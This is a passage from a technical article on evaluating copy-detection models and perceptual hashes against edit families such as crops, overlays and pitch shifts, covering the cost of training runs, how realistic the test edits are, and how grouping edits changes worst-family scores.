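For the songs, training on pitch shifts closes nearly the whole gap, so the spectrogram must contain enough information. The two rows for crops differ only in their features. The coarse patterns give 4% even after training on crops, while all the pixels give 92%, so the patterns lack information the network needs. With all the pixels, training on other families of edits already gives 63%, which means much of the tolerance to crops carries over from other edits.

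The overlay result is harder to interpret. The pixels still contain a smaller version of the photograph, but training on overlays raises detection only to 38%. The network may be unable to use the information, or a single vector may not be enough to describe two pictures. The tester could try a network that produces a separate vector for each part of the picture before concluding that overlays are too difficult.

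A low result after training can also mean that the training went wrong. The tester can find out by checking whether the network matches the pairs it was trained on. If it fails on those too, the network may need to be larger or trained with different settings. If it matches them but fails on new sources, it probably needs training on a greater variety of sources.

### Cost, realism and the choice of families

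The full grid requires 186 training runs: eleven for images, eleven for audio and nine for executables, each repeated for every combination of two feature sets and three random starts. Kazempourradi and colleagues put the price of a server with one graphics processor at about one dollar an hour. At that price, the grid costs about $190 if each run takes an hour and $4,500 if each takes a day. A small network like akash's may be affordable, but training a large image descriptor can require many processors for much longer.

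Testing finished models is much cheaper. In the same benchmark, computing descriptors for a million images cost $0.66 with DINOv2-S and $2.81 with the ISC21 winner. A tester with a small budget can therefore test an existing model on edits that its training did not include. Lu and colleagues ran their detector on AnyPattern this way, without further training, and the larger version ranked the original first for only 37.8% of the copies. Such a test reveals a failure without explaining it, so the tester can then limit the training runs to the families of edits where the model failed.

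Many test edits are unrealistic. AnyPattern, for example, includes heart-shaped crops and pictures repainted in the style of Van Gogh. Such edits help show what a model has learned, but they are a poor basis for predicting how many copies a photo platform will miss. That prediction requires knowing how often people make each kind of edit, and the platform's own records can be misleading because they contain only copies that someone has found. Testers can also upload the test pictures to several popular sites and download them again, which gives realistic edits with known originals.

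Harichandran and colleagues point out that random synthetic data gives testers perfect knowledge of which files are related but does not resemble real files. With real files, testers lack that complete knowledge. They can create realistic files with known relationships by making known edits to real ones, although unnoticed relatives among the originals can still distort the false-match rate.

Testers have no agreed set of edit families, even for a single file type, and how they group edits affects the worst-family result. Suppose a hash detects every mirrored picture but none of the pictures rotated by 15 degrees. The worst family's detection rate is 0% if mirroring and rotation are separate families, but 50% if they form a single "geometry" family with equal numbers of each edit. Testers also can't easily compare the worst family for images with the worst for executables, because a crop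 has no exact counterpart in a program that still has to run.

Testers can reduce the problem by publishing the result for each edit, along with the files or the software that produced them. Other people can then group the edits differently or give more weight to those that matter in their own collection.
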